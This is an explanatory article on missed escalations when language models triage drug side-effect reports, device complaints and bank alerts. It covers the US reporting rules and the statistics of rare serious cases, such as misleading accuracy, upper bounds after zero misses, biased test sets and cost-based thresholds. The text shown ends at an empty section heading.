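# Missed escalations when language models triage safety reports and complaints

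## How safety reports are sorted and where a language model comes in

Triage is the sorting of incoming reports by whether, and how soon, a specialist must look at them. Drug makers, device makers, hospitals and banks triage reports such as accounts of side effects, complaints about equipment and alerts about unusual payments. They receive far more reports than their specialists can study closely, and only a small share describe something serious, so somebody has to make a quick first decision about each one. The decision is either an escalation, which passes the report to a specialist or the next level of review, or a dismissal, which closes the report or sends it to a routine queue without specialist review.

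Organisations now use or test large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make this first decision by reading and labelling free-text reports. If a model escalates a trivial report, a specialist loses some time and corrects the mistake. Dismissing a serious report is called a missed escalation, or a miss, and the report may then never reach anyone who could notice the error.

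Whether dismissing a report counts as a missed escalation depends on the sector's rules. The US rules for medicines, medical devices and banks use quite different criteria, and some of the facts needed to apply them are not in the text of the report.

### A patient's reaction to a medicine

Suppose a woman phones the maker of her blood-pressure tablets to say that she fainted and that her doctor admitted her to hospital. Whether an employee or a contractor takes the call, the legal duty falls on the company that holds the drug's approval. The US regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that company to promptly review all the information it receives about adverse experiences, from any source and any country. An event counts as an adverse experience even if nobody believes the drug caused it.

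The company first has to establish that it has a case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, lists four minimum criteria in *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), its edition of an international guideline. There must be an adverse event or a comparable observation such as an overdose, at least one suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. An age, a sex or initials are enough to make a patient identifiable, but a social-media username alone is not. A remark that "a few patients" felt ill needs follow-up before it becomes a case. A message that meets all four criteria can become an individual case safety report, the standard record of one patient's suspected reaction.

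The next step is to assess seriousness, which has a fixed legal meaning. A reaction is serious if it results in death, threatens life, leads to inpatient hospitalisation or prolongs an existing stay, causes a persistent or significant disability, or is a birth defect. A reaction with none of these outcomes can still be serious as an "important medical event" if it might jeopardise the patient or require treatment to prevent one of them. The rule's examples include convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay and the development of drug dependency. The legal meaning differs from everyday usage, so a very painful headache that the patient endures at home may not count as serious, while the woman's faint does because she was admitted to hospital. A reaction counts as "life-threatening" only if it put the patient at risk of death as it occurred, not if it might have killed in a more severe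 form.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, if the label mentions hepatitis and the patient's liver tissue has died, the reaction is unexpected because it is more severe. Other cases go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. If the label lists fainting as severe as the woman's, her report can wait for the next annual batch. That batch is due within 60 days of the approval's anniversary, so the wait can reach about 14 months.

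A wrong label can cause a company to never report some cases, instead of reporting them late. Periodic reporting does not cover cases from foreign markets, the scientific literature or studies of drugs already on sale, except for information about 15-day reports. If someone marks a serious and unexpected foreign case as non-serious, this rule does not require the company to report it later.

FDA says a company that is unsure whether a reaction is expected should treat it as unexpected. A fatal reaction also counts as unexpected unless the label states that the reaction can be fatal. The definition of seriousness has no such rule for doubtful cases. It leaves the important medical events to "medical and scientific judgement", and a model that sorts by seriousness has to imitate that judgement.

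The clock starts on day zero, the date on which anyone working for the company, contractors included, has enough information to meet the four criteria. If a patient posts the information on a website or app that the company runs, day zero is the date of the post, even if nobody had read it yet. New facts can restart the clock. If the woman calls back a month later and describes a hospital stay she had not mentioned before, the company has 15 days from the second call. An internal correction without new facts does not restart the clock. So when a model classifies a serious case as routine and someone later spots the mistake, the original date still stands and the report may already be overdue.

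### A complaint about an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers fluid or medicine into a patient at a set rate. Suppose a nurse finds one that has stopped without sounding its alarm, restarts the infusion by hand, and reports the fault. The patient is unharmed.

The hospital has its own reporting duties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), it must tell both FDA and the maker about a death to which a device may have contributed, and tell the maker about a serious injury, each within 10 work days. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the maker hears about the silent pump only because someone chose to call.

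After receiving the complaint, the maker must evaluate it. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) applies this duty to all device-related complaints, in any form, including a spoken remark to a sales representative. The maker must send FDA a medical device report within 30 calendar days if the information "reasonably suggests" that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if the malfunction happened again. These criteria are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

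For device complaints, "serious" means something different than it does in drug law. A serious injury is one that threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical or surgical intervention to prevent permanent impairment. Hospitalisation is not one of the criteria. A classifier that works well on drug reports would therefore apply the wrong test to device complaints, even when the two describe the same patient.

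The malfunction branch matters most for the silent pump, and careless readers get it wrong because the complaint contains no injury. FDA tells makers to presume that a malfunction will recur, rather than estimate whether it will, and then to ask whether the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is more than remote. A pump that stops without warning while delivering a drug that keeps someone's blood pressure up would clearly meet that test, so the phrase "no patient harm" is not enough reason to close the file.

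The text of a complaint does not always show whether it must be reported. Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again, and the manufacturer must report any recurrence. The presumption lasts until two years pass without another death or serious injury from that malfunction, or until the manufacturer shows with valid data that the risk is remote. Two complaints with identical wording can therefore need different treatment if one concerns a malfunction that seriously injured someone at another hospital last year.

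A separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations sets a shorter deadline for what it calls 5-day reports. The maker has 5 work days to report if a reportable event shows that it must act to protect public health from an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, or if FDA has asked for such reports in writing. The maker may learn that action is needed from a trend analysis. Forty complaints can each look minor but together reveal a defect, which a model that reads them one at a time will miss. By contrast, FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* describes a programme, open to certain makers since August 2018, for reporting malfunctions in summary form.

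The device rule is unusually explicit about when a maker can dismiss an event. A maker need not report an event if its information would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgement to reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to a death or serious injury, or that a recurrence would be unlikely to. The Code of Federal Regulations gives physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as examples, and requires the maker to keep the information that the qualified person used. The rule does not mention software, but it is hard to see how a maker could keep that record for a complaint that a model closed alone.

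Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a device report is compliant only if the maker has evaluated the event, so a maker cannot skip the judgement by reporting everything. However, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control of records* allows a maker that has already investigated a similar complaint not to investigate again, provided that it records why. A model that matches new complaints to old ones could save a good deal of work, but it could also mistake a new fault for an old one and leave it uninvestigated.

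### A bank's transaction alert

The third item starts with software that banks use to monitor their customers' transactions. The software raises an alert when a pattern matches a rule or reaches a set score. Suppose the owner of a small café deposits $9,000 in cash on four days of the same week. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and each deposit is just under that level. An analyst at the bank opens the alert and decides whether to close it or pass it to an investigator.

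The legal test is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file a suspicious activity report, its notice to the authorities that it suspects a crime, when a transaction passes through the bank or someone attempts one there, when the funds come to at least $5,000 in total, and when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

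- the money comes from illegal activity, or the customer is trying to disguise such money;
- the customer has designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort of thing this customer would normally do, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

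The café owner's deposits suggest evasion of the cash-reporting requirement. They may also have an innocent cause, such as a week of street festivals, which only the customer's history would show. The phrase "reason to suspect" requires far less than proof. It also makes it awkward for a bank to claim it didn't know when the facts were in its own files.

The bank must file its report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but no longer. For matters that need immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, it must also telephone the police or another law enforcement authority at once. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury Department.

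A bank may not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists, and nobody may tell the people involved in the transaction about it. A patient whose complaint goes unanswered may ring again, and a nurse may report the same pump twice, but a money launderer will not object when a bank closes an alert. The three sectors also differ in the records they must keep when they dismiss a report. Drug companies must keep records of all adverse experiences known to them for ten years, and device makers must document the decision not to report. The retention paragraph of the bank rule covers filed reports and their supporting documents, and the rule has no equivalent paragraph for alerts that the bank closes.

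### Misses, needless escalations and under-triage

From here on, a serious case is any report that should be escalated under the sector's rules. This is broader than the legal meaning of "serious" in drug law. The silent pump is a serious case although nobody was hurt, and so are the café deposits if no innocent explanation turns up. Each decision has one of four results.

| | Escalated | Dismissed |
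|---|---|---|
| **Serious case** | Correct escalation | Missed escalation (false negative) |
| **Not a serious case** | Needless escalation (false positive) | Correct dismissal |

An escalation is needless when a specialist opens a report and finds nothing in it that requires attention. The term does not refer to needless filings with the authorities.

The table leaves out urgency. Under-triage is giving a report a lower urgency than it deserves, whether or not anyone dismisses it. Suppose a pump defect calls for a 5-day report, but the maker places it in the ordinary 30-day queue. This is under-triage but not a miss, because a specialist will still read it, perhaps in the third week. If a serious and unexpected drug reaction goes into the periodic batch without a medical reviewer seeing it, it is both under-triaged and missed.

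### Ways of using a model

These systems use language models in roughly four ways. The simplest is a prompted classifier, in which a general-purpose model receives the report with written instructions, such as the legal criteria for seriousness and a few worked examples, and outputs a label. The model isn't trained on the company's own cases. The company can change its behaviour by rewriting the instructions, so the classifier is quick to set up but also easy to alter by accident.

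A fine-tuned classifier takes more preparation, because developers further train an existing language model on past reports and the decisions specialists made about them. The classifier can then estimate the probability that a new report describes a serious case, and the company chooses the threshold above which a report goes to a specialist. The model also learns the earlier specialists' habits, so if they regularly overlooked important medical events that did not lead to a hospital stay, it will tend to overlook them too.

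In their plain form, both kinds of classifier receive only the report, but the legal tests often require more information. Whether a reaction is unexpected depends on the current label. Whether a malfunction is reportable can depend on an injury elsewhere. Applying the third ground in the bank rule requires knowing what is normal for the customer. Some developers therefore build a model that searches the label, the complaint history or the customer file and reads the results before it decides. This is closer to what a competent analyst does, but it adds a new source of error. A search under a misspelt product name returns nothing, and the model may treat the empty result as a clean history.

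In the most limited use, a model only ranks the queue. It scores every report and puts the most worrying ones at the top, and people review them from the top down.

A model's power to dismiss reports depends mainly on what the organisation does with its output. A prompted classifier, a fine-tuned classifier and a model that looks up records can each dismiss a report without human review if the label "not serious" automatically closes the file or moves it to the routine queue. None of them can do so if a specialist reads every report and treats the label as advice. A ranking model closes nothing by itself, but it protects against misses only if staff reach the end of the queue in time. If 1,000 reports arrive each day and staff have time for 800, the 200 ranked lowest stay unread and the next day's reports go above them. After 15 days, a serious drug reaction among those unread reports is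 as late as if the model had closed it.

The consequences of a model's error also depend on the step at which it is used. A drug company may use one model to decide whether an e-mail contains a safety report and another to judge how serious the resulting case is. If the second model misjudges a case, the case stays on file with the wrong label, and a reviewer who searches the files can find it. A report missed by the first model is harder to find because the e-mail stays in a customer-service archive, with no case number, among thousands of messages about prices and deliveries.

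### What is in use in 2026

The largest US system for receiving safety reports changed in March 2026, when FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, or AEMS. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases that cost about $37 million a year to run. At launch, AEMS replaced the databases for drugs, vaccines, animal drugs and animal foods, and FDA scheduled the databases for medical devices, human foods and tobacco products to follow in May. FDA says the system will also handle consumer complaints, reports of regulatory misconduct and submissions from whistleblowers.

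FDA's description of AEMS mentions "AI-based redaction and digitization tools", as well as better analytics and case-processing workflows, which it does not describe further. Redaction removes details such as patients' names before publication, and digitisation turns paper or scanned documents into data. Neither decides which reports a specialist reads. A digitisation tool could still contribute to a miss, because if it misread the hospitalisation box on a form, the error would mislead every later reader, human or machine. The system's supplier makes wider claims about AI agents in AEMS. FDA's descriptions mention neither agents nor AI triage, so they give no basis for saying that a model chooses which of the 6 million reports an FDA reviewer sees.

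Drug companies, device makers and banks do much of the sorting before a report reaches the agency, and outsiders can see little of it. The drug rule requires written procedures for receiving and evaluating reports. A company's use of a model would belong in those procedures, but they are internal documents. The individual case safety report that the company sends has no field for who or what judged the case to be serious, though it has fields for details such as the patient's weight and the drug's lot number. FDA reviewers therefore cannot tell from those fields whether a physician or a language model made the first decision, and they never receive the cases that a model wrongly kept out of the process.

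## Why rare serious cases make a triage model hard to judge

A company that lets a model dismiss reports needs to know how many serious cases the model misses. The base rate is the share of all incoming reports that are serious cases. Sensitivity is the share of serious cases that the model escalates, and the miss rate is the share that it dismisses. Specificity is the share of non-serious reports that the model dismisses. When the base rate is low, common measures of performance barely change with the number of misses, and an affordable test contains too few serious cases to measure the miss rate well.

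### An example with 100,000 reports

Suppose a company receives 100,000 reports in a year and 500 of them are serious cases, a base rate of 0.5%. If its triage model has a sensitivity of 95%, it escalates 475 of the serious cases and misses 25. If the model also has a specificity of 90%, it correctly dismisses 89,550 of the other 99,500 reports and needlessly escalates 9,950.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
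|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious case** | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| **Not a serious case** | 9,950 | 89,550 | 99,500 |
| **Total** | 10,425 | 89,575 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,425 reports the specialists receive, 475, or 4.6%, are serious cases. This share is the model's positive predictive value, also called precision. It is low even though the model finds nearly all the serious cases, because 199 other reports arrive for each serious one. The model wrongly escalates 10% of those other reports, which produces about 21 needless escalations for every correct one.

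Bayes' rule gives the same result from the rates alone. It divides the probability that a report is a serious case and the model escalates it by the probability that the model escalates a report of any kind:

(0.95 × 0.005) ÷ (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.995) = 0.00475 ÷ 0.10425 = 4.6%

With a base rate of 5%, the same model would have a positive predictive value of 33%, so positive predictive value means little unless the base rate is reported too.

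For the dismissed reports, the calculation uses the miss rate and the specificity:

(0.05 × 0.005) ÷ (0.05 × 0.005 + 0.90 × 0.995) = 0.00025 ÷ 0.89575 = 0.028%

The model misses 25 of the 500 serious cases, yet 99.97% of its dismissals are correct, a share that statisticians call the negative predictive value. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. But if the company dismissed every report unread, 99.5% of its dismissals would be correct, because only 0.5% of the reports are serious cases. A model with the same specificity that missed half of all serious cases would reach 99.72%. Even a perfect model would score only half a percentage point higher than dismissing everything. A buyer should instead ask how many serious cases there were and how many the model missed.

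### Why accuracy and F1 hide misses

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The model in the example is 90.0% accurate, while a rule that dismissed every report would be 99.5% accurate and find no serious cases. If the model missed 50 serious cases instead of 25, its accuracy would fall only from 90.025% to 90.000%. One percentage point of specificity affects accuracy 199 times as much as one point of sensitivity, because there are 199 non-serious reports for every serious one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) adds that accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, and that comparing it between samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful.

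Many developers report F1 instead, which leaves out correct dismissals, so the large number of ordinary reports cannot inflate it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that is low whenever either is low. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report on drug-safety monitoring by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), notes that F1 also assumes the two errors are equally bad. Comparing the example with a stricter model, which has a sensitivity of only 60% but a specificity of 99.8%, shows the effect.

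| | Missed serious cases | Needless escalations | Accuracy | F1 | Correct dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model in the example** | 25 | 9,950 | 90.0% | 0.09 | 99.97% |
| **Stricter model** | 200 | 199 | 99.6% | 0.60 | 99.80% |
| **Dismissing everything** | 500 | 0 | 99.5% | 0 | 99.50% |

The stricter model scores much higher on both accuracy and F1, even though it misses eight times as many serious cases. It may still be the better choice if specialists cannot read 10,000 extra reports, but that depends on how much harm a missed case causes, which neither measure reflects.

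Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, found the same conflict in real messages. They had language models sort 300 patient questions from a medical website into four levels of urgency. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average F1 across the four levels (0.475), but it placed 8 of the 63 urgent or emergency messages in the two lower levels. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.404 but placed only one there. Both models are now out of date, but F1 would not show the same difference between newer ones either.

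Drug-safety studies often report a third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen serious case a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary report. *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, a review of 36 studies, found that 24 reported AUROC. Ten reported recall and nine reported sensitivity, which are two names for the share of cases a model finds, so at most 19 studies, about half, reported that share. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that ranks reports well will still miss many serious cases if the company sets the escalation threshold too high.

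Hospital laboratories have this problem when they look for tubes that contain the wrong patient's blood. According to *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, missing such a tube can harm a patient while hardly affecting accuracy or AUROC. The review recommends reporting the false-negative rate, the positive predictive value, the number of alerts per specimens tested and the resulting hours of manual review.

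### How little a test without misses proves

A tester needs enough serious cases to estimate the miss rate. In August 2026, *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, by Glaser, Raghu and colleagues, described a test at the drug maker GSK. Drug companies have to search the scientific literature for reactions to their products, and specialists at GSK do most of this by hand. The team gave a commercial language model 89 articles that a specialist had already assessed. Of these, 25 had an abstract that contained an adverse event, seven contained information about pregnancy, and 29 contained a possible safety signal (a hint of a new risk).

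The team reported that the model identified all three with 100% accuracy. It took 30 minutes, including the time to summarize every article, while human review would take an estimated 890 minutes. Glaser and colleagues conclude that companies could, over time, stop having people review all the literature.

Only the 25 articles with an adverse event can show whether the model misses adverse events. The other 64 show whether it raises needless alarms. If a model's true miss rate is m, and its errors on different articles are independent, the chance that it finds all of n serious cases is (1 − m) to the power n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%. A model with a higher miss rate would be unlikely to pass the test by luck. Solving for m gives:

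upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 cases, the bound on the miss rate is about 11%. At that rate, the company in the example would miss 56 of its 500 serious cases, more than twice as many as with the invented model. The invented model misses one serious case in 20, and it would still have a 28% chance of a perfect score on 25 cases. The bound is about 10% for the 29 articles with possible signals and about 35% for the seven pregnancy articles. A model that missed one pregnancy article in ten would find all seven almost half the time.

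The pregnancy result is weaker still, because the team counted the seven in the full texts but asked the model about the abstracts. If some of the seven mention pregnancy only in the full text, the model had fewer than seven chances to miss a mention. The paper also does not mention a separate set of articles for developing the prompts. If the team adjusted the prompts until they worked on these 89 articles, the model could do worse on new ones.

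Surgeons have long had the same problem judging the risk of an operation that has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them of a shortcut from the statistician Hanley. After n operations without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, when n is above 30. The shortcut is close to the exact formula for large n but overestimates this upper limit for small n, giving 43% instead of 35% for seven operations.

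The bootstrap, a common statistical method, can conceal the uncertainty completely. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, so if those results contain no errors, no new sample can contain one, and the interval has no width. Zhou and Li report that none of the four leading language models they tested placed any of 26 emergencies two or more levels too low, and their bootstrap 95% interval for the rate of such errors runs from 0.000 to 0.000. With no errors in 26 cases, the exact upper bound is about 11%. Zhou and Li do caution in their text that the zero does not guarantee safety.

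To show with the same confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of serious cases, a tester needs to run it on 299 serious cases without a miss. At a base rate of 0.5%, finding that many takes about 59,800 randomly chosen reports. If a specialist needed ten minutes to label each one, as Glaser and colleagues estimate for an article, the labelling would take almost 10,000 hours. If the model missed one case, the tester would need 473 serious cases, or about 94,600 reports. Even a model with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 serious cases without a miss.

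A large test set therefore can't reliably show how often a model misses serious cases if it contains few of them. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compared models on large international collections of X-rays in which some rare findings occurred in as few as 3 to 21 examinations. It concluded that sampling noise dominated the estimates for these findings. With three positive examinations, a model that catches all three could still have a true miss rate of 63%.

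The upper bound is the highest miss rate the test could not rule out, so the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such bounds can lead to worse decisions when people use them as cautious estimates. For example, a company that compared two models by their bounds would tend to choose the one with the larger test, whether or not it was better. The paper recommends combining the test result with all other available evidence, such as results on similar reports, and basing the decision on the full range of plausible rates.

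### Adding serious cases to the test

Few companies will label 60,000 reports every time they change a model. The usual remedy is enrichment, which means adding serious cases to the test set until it has enough. CIOMS accepts that drug-safety tests may need enrichment because random samples often contain too few serious cases. But it warns that the results can mislead.

Testing a model on a set with too many serious cases inflates its precision and F1. Suppose the company tests its model on 500 serious cases and 500 other reports. The model escalates 475 of the first group and 50 of the second, so its precision is 90% and its F1 is 0.93. In use, where serious cases are much rarer, the same model has a precision of 4.6% and an F1 of 0.09. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the mix of cases, so a buyer can combine them with the real base rate using Bayes' rule to get realistic predictive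 values. CIOMS also suggests checking precision directly by running the model on a random sample and having people label everything it flags. This check cannot reveal misses, because people label only the reports the model flags.

A more serious distortion affects sensitivity itself, because the method testers use to find extra serious cases can miss many of the same reports the model misses. Suppose they search the archive for words such as "died" and "hospital" and find 400 of the 500 serious cases. The other 100 describe serious events in vaguer words. If the model catches 396 of the first group and 79 of the second, its overall sensitivity is 95%. A test built from the keyword search would show 99%, because it would leave out 21 of the model's 25 misses.

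Zhou and Li built their test set with a search of this kind. They scored more than 110,000 messages on emergency keywords and on phrases in the doctor's reply that urged the patient to seek care, then favoured messages with high scores. The doctors' replies may have brought in some emergencies that patients described in mild terms, but the method still favours obvious ones. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) list a lack of difficult positive cases and an unrealistic mix of classes among the pitfalls of testing on rare events. Noren also worked on the CIOMS report, so this is not independent support for CIOMS.

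Testers can reduce the bias by also sampling at random from the reports the search did not find and weighting the results by the size of each group. But serious cases are even rarer among those reports than in the archive as a whole, so testers again have to label thousands of reports to find a few.

Testers can avoid the search by using synthetic cases, which are serious reports invented by a tester or another language model. These take little effort to produce and are useful for checking a specific weakness, such as whether the model escalates a silent infusion pump when nobody was hurt. They are much less useful for estimating the overall miss rate, because someone inventing a serious report tends to make the seriousness plain, whereas a real caller may mention a hospital stay in passing or leave it out. Clear cases can make a model look better than it is. In Zhou and Li's data, people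 who checked the labels assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 85% of them in a set of 40 messages chosen as clear examples, but only 62% in the 300-message test set.

Synthetic cases also make a sample look larger than it is. If a tester has a model rewrite 30 real cases ten times each, the 300 results are not independent, so finding no missed escalations among them does not bring the upper bound on the miss rate below 1%.

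### Old decisions as the standard of truth

Companies already have large archives of reports with the decisions specialists made about them. Using these decisions as the correct answers costs almost nothing, and Glaser and colleagues did so in the GSK study. Their 100% result means only that the model agreed with the earlier specialist on all 89 articles. If both had missed an adverse event, the test would have counted the model's answer as correct.

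Suppose the company's specialists filed 50 of the 500 serious cases in last year's archive as routine. Scored against their labels, a model that copied the specialists exactly would have a sensitivity of 100% and still miss 50 serious cases. A better model that escalated those 50 would have them counted as false positives. Checking only the reports on which model and specialist disagree would still leave out every case that both missed.

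People are especially likely to overlook rare things, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Taking the majority answer of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote corrects errors only when each voter is right more often than wrong.

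In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues used a commercial platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One image in five showed a cancerous cell, and the proportion was the same among the images that came with feedback. Labels that combined nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Image classifiers trained on these labels missed 24% when checked against the true answers, so most of the labelling error carried over. Misses fell when half of the feedback images showed a cancerous cell, which suggests that an organisation can improve its labels without hiring better labellers.

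The percentages do not carry over to a company archive, because the participants were students and people competing for prizes rather than drug-safety specialists, and they judged blood cells rather than written complaints. The error probably runs in the same direction in triage, where serious cases are often much rarer than one in ten.

CIOMS recommends that companies clarify what each category in an old archive meant, drop decisions that followed outdated rules, and have several people label at least part of the data. The people who label a test set should preferably not know which model it will test. Relabeling takes time, but it is the only one of these remedies that can uncover a serious case filed as routine.

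### When the base rate in use is different

Escalating every report above a probability threshold works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the reports it gives a 1% probability is serious. A model that is well calibrated on its test set can be badly calibrated in use just because the base rate of serious cases is different. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker showed in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that such a difference makes the probabilities invalid, and gave a procedure for correcting them.

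The correction is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 90% equals odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a report is a serious case equal the odds given by the base rate, multiplied by a factor for how much more typical the report's text is of serious cases than of others. When only the base rate changes, that factor stays the same, so one multiplication is enough:

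odds in use = model's odds × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds in the test data)

Suppose a developer trained and tested a model on a set in which half the reports were serious, so the odds of a serious case were 1 to 1. In use, only 0.5% of reports are serious, which is odds of 1 to 199. If the model gives a report a 90% chance of being serious, its odds are 9 to 1. Correcting for the lower base rate changes them to 9 to 199, a probability of 4.3%. Without the correction, specialists would receive far more needless escalations than the threshold implies.

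Misses result from the opposite error, when the model's probabilities are too low. Suppose a model is calibrated for a base rate of 0.5%, the company escalates everything above 1%, and a faulty batch of medicine raises the base rate to 2%. The base-rate odds are now about four times as high. A report that the model rates at 0.4% has a true probability of 1.6%, so the company dismisses it even though it should be escalated under the company's own rule. The error would not show up in AUROC, because correcting it changes every probability but not the order of the reports.

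*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) and Flores and colleagues derive the same correction. It assumes that serious and ordinary reports each look the same in use as in the test, and that only their proportions change. Flores and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable for many clinical problems. It is doubtful for the faulty batch, where the additional serious cases may all describe one reaction that was absent from the test set. The correction would then raise every report's odds of being serious by the same factor, but the model would still not recognise the new reaction.

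The model's original probabilities must also be reliable. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibrating first. A prompted language model always needs this step, because nobody knows what base rate, if any, its stated probabilities reflect. The company has to compare those probabilities with the correct labels for a set of reports, then use that set's base rate as the starting point for the correction.

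Finally, the company has to know the base rate in use, which Flores and colleagues acknowledge may be uncertain or drift over time. If 0.5% of reports are serious, labelling 1,000 random reports would turn up about five serious cases, but finding five is compatible with a base rate anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2%. The corrected odds for the same report differ by a factor of seven between the two ends of that range. A company can narrow the range by sampling dismissed reports after launch, but until then, a model's estimate that a report has a 1% chance of being serious is only rough.

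## Weighing a missed case against a needless escalation

Even if a company knows that a report has a 1% chance of being a serious case, it still has to decide whether that is enough to escalate it. The decision depends on how the harm from missing a serious case compares with the burden of a review.

### Deriving the threshold

Let r be the cost of one specialist review, L the cost of one missed serious case, and p the probability that a given report is a serious case. Escalating the report costs r, whether or not it turns out to be serious. Dismissing it costs L if it is serious and nothing otherwise, so the average cost of dismissal is p × L. Escalation is cheaper when p × L exceeds r:

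escalate when p > r/L

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the company should escalate every report with more than a 0.1% chance of being serious. Only the ratio matters, so the company can measure L in reviews instead of dollars.

This is a special case of a rule for unequal error costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave each of the four possible results its own cost and worked out the probability at which both decisions cost the same. In the terms used here, with each name standing for the cost of that result:

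threshold = (needless escalation − correct dismissal) ÷ (needless escalation − correct dismissal + miss − correct escalation)

Escalating a case carries a loss of r whether or not the case is serious, a correct dismissal carries a loss of 0, and a miss carries a loss of L, so the threshold is r ÷ (r + L − r), or r/L. Elkan's version also allows for specialists' mistakes. If specialists overlook a share h of the serious cases they review, escalating a serious case carries an average loss of r + hL, and the threshold rises to r ÷ ((1 − h) × L).

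A classifier that picks the more likely label has a threshold of 50%, which is right only if missing a case is twice as bad as doing a review. Developers often try to correct this by changing the mix of training examples. Elkan's formula for moving the threshold from 50% to 0.1% this way would require keeping only one in every 999 ordinary reports. Elkan argues that such rebalancing has little effect on the standard methods of the time, and recommends training on the unaltered data, then applying the threshold to the model's probabilities.

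That advice assumes that the model's scores are spread out enough for the choice of threshold to matter. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, asked eight language models to score from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two similar names or addresses matched. Most scores were below 10 or above 90, and moving the threshold between 80 and 95 hardly changed the share of true matches found. They conclude that users could probably choose a very high threshold without losing many matches. But a company that wants fewer misses would need to lower the threshold, and a moderate reduction will not recover a true match that the model scored near zero.

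### Applying the rule to 100,000 reports

In the earlier example, 25 of the 89,575 dismissed reports were serious cases, or 0.028%. Reviewing them all would mean about 3,583 reviews for each serious case (89,575 ÷ 25). If a review takes ten minutes, that is about 600 hours of a specialist's time. Dismissing them all is better than reviewing them all only if missing one serious case is less bad than spending those 600 hours.

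The table gives the total cost of four policies, measured in reviews. It assumes that specialists recognise every serious case they read.

| | Reviews | Misses | Total cost if L = 1,000 | Total cost if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model in the example** | 10,425 | 25 | 35,425 | 260,425 |
| **Stricter model** | 499 | 200 | 200,499 | 2,000,499 |
| **Reviewing everything** | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
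| **Dismissing everything** | 0 | 500 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |

If a miss counts as 1,000 reviews, using the model has the lowest total loss of any policy, about a third of the loss from reviewing everything. If a miss counts as 10,000 reviews, the same model, with the same accuracy, produces more than two and a half times the loss of having specialists read every report. The stricter model had a much higher F1 score, but its total loss is lower than the first model's only if a miss counts as less than about 57 reviews.

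The company also has to allow for its uncertainty about the number of misses. A perfect score on 25 serious cases cannot rule out a miss rate of 11%, and at that rate the break-even harm of a miss would fall from the equivalent of 3,583 reviews to 1,600.

The 0.028% figure is an average, and some of the dismissed reports are much more likely to be serious than others. If L is 10,000, the threshold is 0.01%, so the company could in principle review only the reports above that level and dismiss the rest. To do this, it would need probability estimates that are reliable at 0.01%. To confirm that a group of reports is below that level, specialists would have to label about 30,000 of them and find no serious cases.

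### When some misses are worse than others

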